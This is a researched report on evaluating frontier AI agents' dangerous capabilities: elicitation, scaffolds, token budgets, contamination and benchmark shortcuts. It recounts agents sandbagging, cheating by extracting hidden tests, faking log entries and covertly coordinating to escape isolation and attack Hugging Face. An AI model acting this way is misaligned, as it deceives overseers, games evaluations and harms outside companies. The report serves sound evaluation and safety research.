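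Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Coefficient Giving wants evaluations to establish reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". The qualification is necessary, since nobody can say what a model would do with unlimited money and techniques that don't exist yet. But an evaluator can ask what a particular group could get from the model with the money and skill it is likely to have. Suppose *C* is the set of all the test conditions that group could create, and *T* is the part of *C* that the evaluator tries. Then

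best true success rate in *T* ≤ best true success rate in *C*

The elicitation gap is the difference between an agent's best performance in testing and the most it can do. Testing under more conditions can narrow the gap, but no test result can show that it is zero.

The inequality holds for true success rates, but measured rates are also affected by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each task whichever prompt is used. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. Evaluators can avoid this overestimate by choosing the prompt using one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

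### What can hold a score down

| Condition | How a poor choice lowers the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions from the benchmark and the scaffold contradict each other |
| Scaffold | The software makes the model work in a way that doesn't suit it |
| Tools | The agent lacks a program that any attacker would install |
| Fine-tuning | The model has the knowledge but no training in acting as an agent |
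| Running budget | The run ends before the agent has finished |
| Number of attempts | The evaluator records a failure where an attacker would try again |

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of records of agents' runs and collected cases from published evaluations. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. In their own study of τ-bench's airline tasks, faulty and ambiguous tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly half how often the leading agents could solve the same task in all five attempts. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have attributed all of these failures to the models.

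### Ten tries at a 10% chance

Over ten independent tries, an agent with a 10% chance per try succeeds at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The 65% is the right figure when failures do the attacker little harm and a success is easy to recognise. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy on their own computer, where nobody else sees the failed attempts and a working attack is obvious.

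For an agent trying to switch off its developer's monitoring, 10% is closer to the truth, because staff may shut the agent down after one failure. Many threats fall in between. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts and end the attack when they do, an agent with a 10% chance per try and up to ten tries succeeds 18% of the time. Other threats require success every time. An agent that must stay hidden in ten networks, with a 90% chance in each, stays hidden in all ten only 35% of the time.

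How much retries help also depends on whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. In UK AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit new answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised the share solved by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain is overstated, because a question counted as solved if any of the answers was correct, and a user would not know which one to believe. The 25-point gain is the better guide to hacking, because a hacker gets feedback from the target. Someone following an agent's advice on making a weapon may not find out that the advice is wrong until an expensive trial fails.

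### A new scaffold for CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In late 2025, the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models under standard conditions, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its usual scaffold, CORE-Agent, and the model scored 42%. Another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 95% after the team corrected errors in the grading.

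The new scaffold did not help every model. These are the scores before the corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 looked better than its successor, Opus 4.5, when both ran with CORE-Agent, but far worse when both ran with Claude Code. The team had assumed that one scaffold could serve all models fairly, and it now doubts this. It suggests two unconfirmed explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

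The higher score did not come from spending more. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run cost $87, while the two runs that scored 42% cost over $150 each.

The grading errors affected nine tasks. In eight, the scoring program had rejected answers that the team judged correct, for example because of a tiny rounding error. The ninth was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so few of them got far enough to expose these faults. Such errors therefore lower the scores of the most capable agents especially, and evaluators of dangerous abilities most need to measure those agents correctly.

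The gain from changing scaffolds can differ between benchmarks, so evaluators can't correct for a weak scaffold by adding 36 points to every score. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and found that neither product gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. Moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code nearly doubled its score on CORE-Bench but apparently didn't improve its results on METR's tasks. Evaluators therefore have to try several scaffolds on each benchmark, including the developer's own.

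### Larger running budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, counting what the model reads, its reasoning and its output. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports what happened when the institute's researchers raised these limits.

Larger token budgets let models complete much longer hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take 14 hours. No model finished the simulated company network The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a lower limit would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that the attack was beyond current models.

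A low token limit hides an agent's ability to do the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens it needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. UK AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Many dangerous projects would take people weeks, so an evaluator who wants to rule out that an agent could complete them may need a limit well above 50 million tokens.

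Token limits also make progress look slower than it is. Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by nearly 40%. Forecasts based on tests with low token limits could therefore predict a dangerous ability much too late.

These gains are affordable so far. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March, reports an average cost of about $10 per run at the 50-million-token limit and a maximum below $60. At that average, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550. The larger budget was worthwhile because agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

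Each further gain costs more than the last. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. To get the next 5.4 points, the evaluator would have to pay for 100 million tokens.

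More tokens help much less on some other benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, though the gain varied widely between models. Going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a budget hundreds of times larger also added only 0.3 points. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack or a program. Estimates of hacking ability may therefore be too low, since scores for all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still rising at the token limit.

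A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the agent can do. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but it shows only that more tokens no longer help with that scaffold. UK AISI now recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. Scores at high budgets suggest what a rich attacker could do with the agent, and scores at low budgets suggest what an amateur could afford to do.

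Irregular proposes judging whether an attack would be economical by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When each attempt has a very small token budget, hardly any succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating the cost to an attacker with limited money, but an evaluator looking for an upper bound on what the agent can do should use a larger one, since a government may not mind paying ten times as much.

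### How much training adds

Early evidence on elicitation suggested that evaluators would not miss much of what an agent could do. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, from repairing servers to answering research questions. The original model, which had learned only to continue text, scored 5%. Further training by OpenAI, including training to follow instructions, raised the score to 30% with the same basic scaffold.

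METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders would find it hard to add much to a model that its developer had already trained well for agent work.

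The study found that performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, but hacking agents in 2026 still improve as their token budget grows to a hundred times that. Claude Code's 36-point gain on CORE-Bench came from the scaffold alone. Given both results, METR's tentative conclusion no longer holds in general.

METR qualified its figures. Its tasks were not especially dangerous, and it noted that developers may have left more room for improvement on abilities they had never tried to develop. It could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allows a narrow range of methods, while someone who stole a copy of the model could use any method.

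METR's evaluation protocol accounts for this uncertainty with a safety margin, which means a model counts as dangerous when its measured score is still somewhat below the threshold. The right size for the margin is hard to choose. Based on the 2024 study, it would have been about 8 points, and based on CORE-Bench, more than four times that. A margin also works poorly when the agent scores zero on a test, because nobody can tell from a zero how close the agent was to succeeding.

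### When the agent refuses

Many benchmarks count refusals as failures. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model explicitly declines the task, from soft ones, in which it stops working without explanation. Automated scoring can't distinguish a soft refusal from an inability to continue, so a person has to read the records.

An evaluator who can't prevent refusals can at least report a range of possible scores. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20. It would have solved between 50 and 70 if it had attempted them all, and a cautious developer should assume 70. With many refusals, the range becomes too wide to be useful.

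Testing a version of the model without safety training avoids the problem. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called "railfree". Only the developer can easily supply one, and it has good reason to restrict access because the version would be valuable to criminals.

METR recommends harmless-looking tasks that use the same skill as the harmful ones. These need no special access, but they may leave out the knowledge that makes the harmful tasks difficult. Evaluators could check this by giving both kinds of task to one model that doesn't refuse. If the model scores similarly on both, evaluators can use the harmless tasks on other models with more confidence.

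### When the agent underperforms on purpose

A model that refuses usually says so, but a sandbagging model gives wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong deliberately. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its final answers were the same as those of a model that had never considered underperforming, so the difference showed only in the written reasoning. Written reasoning may also leave out things that influence a model.

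To underperform only during tests, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

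A model that recognises a test of ability will score lower only if it also has some reason to do badly. Most students, for example, try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. Awareness is a more serious problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well only when watched will pass them.

Evaluators can try to disguise a test, but tests of dangerous abilities are hard to disguise. A network containing a secret string labelled as a flag is plainly artificial, and no responsible evaluator would attack a real hospital to make the task realistic. Fine-tuning may work better, because a little training on correct solutions may bring out an ability the model is hiding. In 2025, Coefficient Giving listed the reliability of this method as an open question.

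Researchers can test methods for drawing out a model's full ability on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. They train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and a second team tries to recover the ability without the password. Suppose the model solves 60% of the tasks with the password and 10% without it. If the second team gets it to 55%, they have recovered 45 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 90%. Coefficient Giving cites *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* as an example of this work.

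With this design, researchers know how much ability the password hides, so they can check how much of it a method recovers. With an ordinary model, a method that brings out very little might be a bad method or might have found everything there was. But a planted password may be easier to get round than a strategy the model has adopted for itself, and a model that understood why researchers were training it might try to underperform in that training as well. So a method that fails on password-locked models is not good enough for real ones, though one that succeeds could still fail on real ones.

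### What outside evaluators receive

Most of these techniques require something only the developer can provide. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what a well-established outside evaluator could get.

| What the evaluator needs | What it is for | What OpenAI gave METR |
|---|---|---|
| A version that doesn't refuse | Measuring ability on harmful tasks | The "railfree" version |
| The model's full reasoning | Detecting sandbagging and cheating | Access to the raw reasoning |
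| The developer's best scaffold | Avoiding an artificially low score | A guide to setting up Codex |
| Fine-tuning | Bringing out hidden abilities | Not among the access METR listed |
| Freedom to publish | Letting others judge the result | Publication only after OpenAI's approval |

This access is far better than a public account with the safeguards switched on. But METR could not fine-tune the model, so it could not test whether a little training would have raised the model's score. METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

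Outside evaluators also have little time. According to Apollo Research, until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. METR's suite alone takes one or two weeks to run, which leaves little time to try several scaffolds, read the failed runs and test again. The developer's staff may have been using the model for months before outside evaluators see it. Apollo points out that testing final versions could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents broke into another firm's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

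A developer that fears theft wants to give as few people as possible access to its models, and an outsider who can fine-tune a model or see its full reasoning may learn valuable secrets about how it works. Coefficient Giving warned in 2025 that tighter security would make independent testing harder. A partial solution is to let outsiders fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers, so that they can't take a copy of the model. However, the developer then decides which methods they may use.

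### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can study a model during training, talk to the people who built it and use the company's own tools, so this could remove several obstacles to good elicitation.

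Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Not knowing the design is probably a minor handicap for elicitation, because an evaluator can still prompt, run and fine-tune a model.

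Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Other evaluators have fewer rights so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

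On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the computation inside models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for a particular assessment, not the general access of an employee. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like ordinary contract work.

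Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether monitoring would catch them, so it will only partly show what they can do. METR's first assessment comes closest to showing this. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within the agreed limits, METR can set its own priorities, run elicitation experiments and test versions of the model saved during training. If an ability appears in an early version and disappears later, METR would have reason to suspect that the final model is hiding it.

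Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Employees must also be willing to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. An embedded evaluator who can't speak freely with staff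 may never learn about the prompt or scaffold that got the best results inside the company. Apollo's reports are to list the questions it could not assess, which readers can use to judge whether to treat its findings as an upper bound.

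## High scores earned without the skill

Better elicitation corrects scores that are too low. But an agent can also get a high score without having the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose a task requires an agent to find a flaw in a website's login form and use it to take a flag from the database. The agent could get the flag without that skill in three quite different ways:

- **Contamination** is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. The agent may remember a published solution to this very task.
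- **Training to the test** means training a model on many tasks in the same format. The agent may have learned that in tasks laid out like this one, the flaw is always in the login form.
- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. The agent may find a copy of the flag in a file that the evaluator forgot to delete, or it may tamper with the scoring program.

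The record of a run usually contains traces of reward hacking, which happens during the run. The record may look normal despite contamination or training to the test, because both happen beforehand.

### Remembered answers

Evaluators often keep their tasks private to prevent contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that this keeps only the tasks themselves out of the training data. The training data may still include the material used to write them. For example, someone could write a private genetics test from published case reports, and a model trained on those reports could answer from memory. Cybersecurity has the same problem, because builders usually need a publicly documented answer before they can write a task. Similarly, a task may ask a model to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease. If the model's training data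 include the later discovery, it can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

The most direct way to check whether an agent has memorised a solution is to compare its answer with the official one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark based partly on past changes to public projects, made this comparison for solutions that passed. On two measures of similarity, solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.08 and 0.16, far below what copying would produce. Word-for-word copying is therefore unlikely, but a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write different code. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. This is better than not screening, but Anthropic was judging which of its own model's successes looked suspicious.

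Evaluators can also check whether a model can produce details of the benchmark that it should not have access to. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, against up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models had memorized parts of the benchmark. But a single correct path is weak evidence of this, because models often get paths right for other files too.

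Statistical methods for detecting contamination rely on subtler signs, such as a model's unusual confidence in the wording of a test question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated some models and tried ten such methods on them. Several worked at first, but the signs faded after further training. In another setting, almost all the methods did little better than guessing. The contaminated models were also more confident about similar questions they had never seen, so their confidence did not show whether they had memorized a question or were only familiar with its type. An evaluator who finds no sign of contamination in a model with secret training data should therefore report that it is unknown whether the model was contaminated.

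### Familiar formats

Familiarity with a type of question can raise a score even when every question is new. Angulo and colleagues give the example of models that had apparently learned a template for mathematics problems. These models score well on newly written problems but often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

An evaluator can test whether an agent relies on the format of the tasks by changing them in ways that should not affect their difficulty, then comparing its scores on the original and altered versions. Angulo and colleagues want the evaluator to choose the changes before seeing any scores, and to publish both results. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 original tasks and 62 of 100 altered ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points, so the 18-point gap is evidence that the agent relied on the format. The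 changes may have made the tasks harder by accident, so the gap isn't proof.

For hacking tasks, the evaluator could move the flaw to a different part of the website, or replace the flag with a realistic goal such as changing a customer's record. If the score falls sharply, the original score overstated the danger. If the score barely changes, the model learned a real skill by practising on benchmark tasks, and that skill is as dangerous as one learned any other way.

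### Whether success required the ability

A score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call this requirement protocol validity. The protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the information the agent can reach, the actions it can take, the scoring rule and any checks on how the agent succeeded. Zhu and colleagues' checklist contains a similar "only if" condition, but for tasks rather than the whole protocol.

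A score becomes misleading in three steps:

1. **Expose.** The protocol makes a shortcut available, such as a readable file of answers.
2. **Exploit.** The agent uses the shortcut.
3. **Mislead.** The scoring program gives credit for the result, and the score overstates the agent's ability.

Opening a file that contains the answers makes an agent's score misleading only if the agent uses those answers and gets credit for them. A score can also be misleading when the agent does nothing. In one WildClawBench task, the scoring program gave full marks to an empty submission.

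An agent can earn a high score without the skill even if it breaks no rules. A manual check cited in *Cross-Context Verification* found that for about a third of the successful SWE-bench solutions, the answer was already in the problem description or the comments. Success on those problems is little evidence of whether the agent could have found the answer itself.

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut with a quantity they call the mislead gap:

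G = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

*S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut, and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In one test case, the agent received data on several variables and had to work out which caused which. The program that generated the data always put causes in earlier columns than their effects. A method that assumed this order scored 0.639, while the same method without the assumption scored 0.018. The gap was 0.621, so nearly all of the score came from the column order.

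| Benchmark or test case | Shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The scoring program accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | The scoring had a loophole | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback gave away information about the hidden target | 0.835 |
| Cause and effect | The data listed causes before effects | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agents could find the research paper behind the question | 0.447 |

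These gaps are not typical of benchmarks in general. Shao and colleagues could calculate G only where they had a suitable comparison score, and people are more likely to investigate a shortcut that changes scores a lot.

### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues also searched the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. For each suspicious passage, an AI judge, normally OpenAI's GPT-5.5, decided whether the protocol had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it and whether the result had earned credit. The judge had to cite the exact lines supporting each decision, and the researchers' software checked that those lines existed.

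| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a misleading shortcut or scoring fault | How the runs were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Successful runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | Not preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
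| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | Not preselected as suspicious |
| Five internal test suites | 981 | 3 (0.3%) | Not preselected as suspicious |

The average over all the runs, 18%, means very little because the samples differ so much. The result for Frontier Science, a set of research questions, is more informative. The models GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 960 attempts and passed 494 (51%). In most of the flagged runs, the agents found the paper that contained the solution and copied from it. Counting all 331 suspect successes as failures lowers the pass rate to 17%. That is probably too harsh, since the agents might have solved some of those questions without the paper.

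The internal suites had almost no findings. Private tasks may well give agents less to look up, but outsiders can't inspect these suites to check.

The judge's flags are more reliable where shortcuts are common. People labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs by hand. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs that involved copying, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 with original work. (In the other three, the model had answered from memory without using tools.) So 29 of its 31 flags, or 94%, were correct. If only 20% of the runs had involved copying, and the judge had made errors at the same rates, only about half of its flags would have been correct. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on some other benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 820 runs on five of them. The judge missed about a quarter of the copying in the hand-labelled sample, so the total for Frontier Science may be too low.

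### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another run, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold.

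| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The agent could not have solved the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The agent would have done as well on these tasks as on others of the same length |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | The agent could have solved the task honestly |

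Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These differences become larger when results are expressed as a time horizon. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the 89-day doubling time that METR measured on this suite.

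Runs in which an agent cheats can be counted as failures, counted as successes or left out, and each choice rests on a doubtful assumption. An agent may cheat on a task it could have solved because cheating takes less work, so counting every such run as a failure can make it look too weak. Counting the runs as successes can make it look much too strong, because a programmer at work has no hidden test to extract. Leaving them out can bias the results, because agents have more reason to cheat on tasks they find hard. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

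Even GPT-5.6's rank depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other scores OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This was a reasonable guess but a weak safeguard, because an evaluator who uses the trend to fill in a missing measurement will overlook any model that departs from it, and developers most need to know about those models.

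A better solution would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, which would give something close to *S*(intended). Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. But if a later model appears to cheat less, it may just have become better at hiding its cheating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to capture a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure its models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

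METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents instead found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

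The agents' messages and written reasoning suggest that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking, but they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about that check. METR thinks this was a more important reason for the search than stealing answers.

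OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the right flag, because they believed there was a second check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

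Faulty tasks contributed to the attack. ExploitGym's builders estimate that 30–40% of the target programs may be impossible to break into using the specified flaw. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents given impossible tasks rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

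The test failed to measure the intended skill, because an agent could pass without using the flaw in its task, and even an excellent hacker could fail if its task was impossible. Yet the records are strong evidence of hacking ability. The agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems, none of them planted, and combined them to break into a company that was not part of the test. Very few harmless agents could have done the same. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed the test's best evidence of danger.

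This evidence is mostly about a large group of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some of which ran for days, and METR believes that together they reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a lot of time. The incident therefore doesn't show how often one agent with an ordinary budget would succeed. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about how customers' agents will behave, but it doesn't change the model's abilities.

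The same reasoning applies to METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. A run where the model extracts hidden code counts as a failure at programming, but someone assessing its hacking ability should read that run first. Evaluators can record both whether the agent did the intended task and what it accomplished instead.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping tasks private costs little, but it won't stop an agent from reading a flag that someone left on its computer. Private tasks can also leak during testing, because an evaluator who uses a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there. Keeping tasks private also makes it harder for outsiders to check for broken ones.

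Fresh tasks help prevent agents from scoring well by remembering old answers, but experts have to write them. Using a program to generate new versions costs much less, but agents may learn the patterns in its output, as the cause-and-effect example shows. Shao and colleagues warn that replacing the tasks can also leave the old shortcut in place. If agents can read the answer file, putting new answers in the same file doesn't help.

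An isolated grader keeps the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach. Terminal-Bench adds the test files only after the agent has finished. Bercovich also recommends testing an agent's work with a clean copy of the surrounding code, in case the agent has altered the original. These measures are easy to adopt. Stronger isolation is harder because long tasks often require software packages, feedback or internet access, and any service an agent can reach could let it escape. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to supply them with software.

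Before releasing a task, builders can look for shortcuts by asking an agent to cheat on it. Bercovich has automated this for new Terminal-Bench tasks. A related audit of five public benchmarks of command-line work found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks. An agent that could honestly solve half of the vulnerable tasks and half of the rest would score about 57.5% instead of 50% if it cheated on every vulnerable one. The extra runs cost little compared with writing a hard task, but builders have to repeat them for each more capable model, which may find shortcuts that earlier models missed.

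Reviewers should look for impossible tasks at the same time, and agents should have a way to report them. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. To avoid the work, an agent might then claim that a hard task is broken, so someone has to know which tasks are actually broken.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators also have to read the logs, because no builder can foresee every shortcut and a pass looks the same however the agent earned it. Evaluators reading logs have seen hacking agents find the answers to capture-the-flag tasks on blogs, and web-browsing agents visit the online dataset that contained their benchmark. A reader needs the task's full instructions as well as the agent's actions, since searching the web may be allowed in one task and forbidden in another. If the goal is to show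 that an agent is willing to delete a database, one confirmed case is enough, so the reader should try above all not to miss any. If the goal is to estimate how often agents cheat, the reader also has to avoid false alarms.

Reading many logs is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI over six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 logs, more than a typical run on Zero Energy cost. Most of the logs were too long for people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it.

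The logs may also be wrong. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of those METR examined. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful fakes would be harder to find. Evaluators therefore need a separate record of network activity that the agent can't alter.

Automatic monitoring during a run can limit harm as well as help investigators explain it afterwards. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring in all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

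An agent may look up an answer in one run and not in another, so a benchmark's builder can't certify in advance that nobody will cheat on it. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to publish what they checked next to each score. They reviewed 41 documents that reported evaluations or released models and benchmarks, and found none that dealt with every kind of contamination they distinguish, including answers found during a run. Their reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the finding is only a rough guide to current practice.

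An evaluator with little money can begin by checking successful runs on the hardest tasks, since these most affect whether an agent is judged dangerous. With six runs of each of METR's 31 longest tasks, there are at most 186 successes to check per model, and far fewer if the model fails most runs.

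## How test results compare with what agents do in the real world

An agent can solve every test task without cheating and still do much worse outside the test, because attackers and researchers rarely have such clearly defined problems. It can also do much better, because they can give it a larger budget, better software and a person to correct it. To find out which effect is larger, evaluators have to compare test scores with results from real work.

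### Clean tasks and messy work

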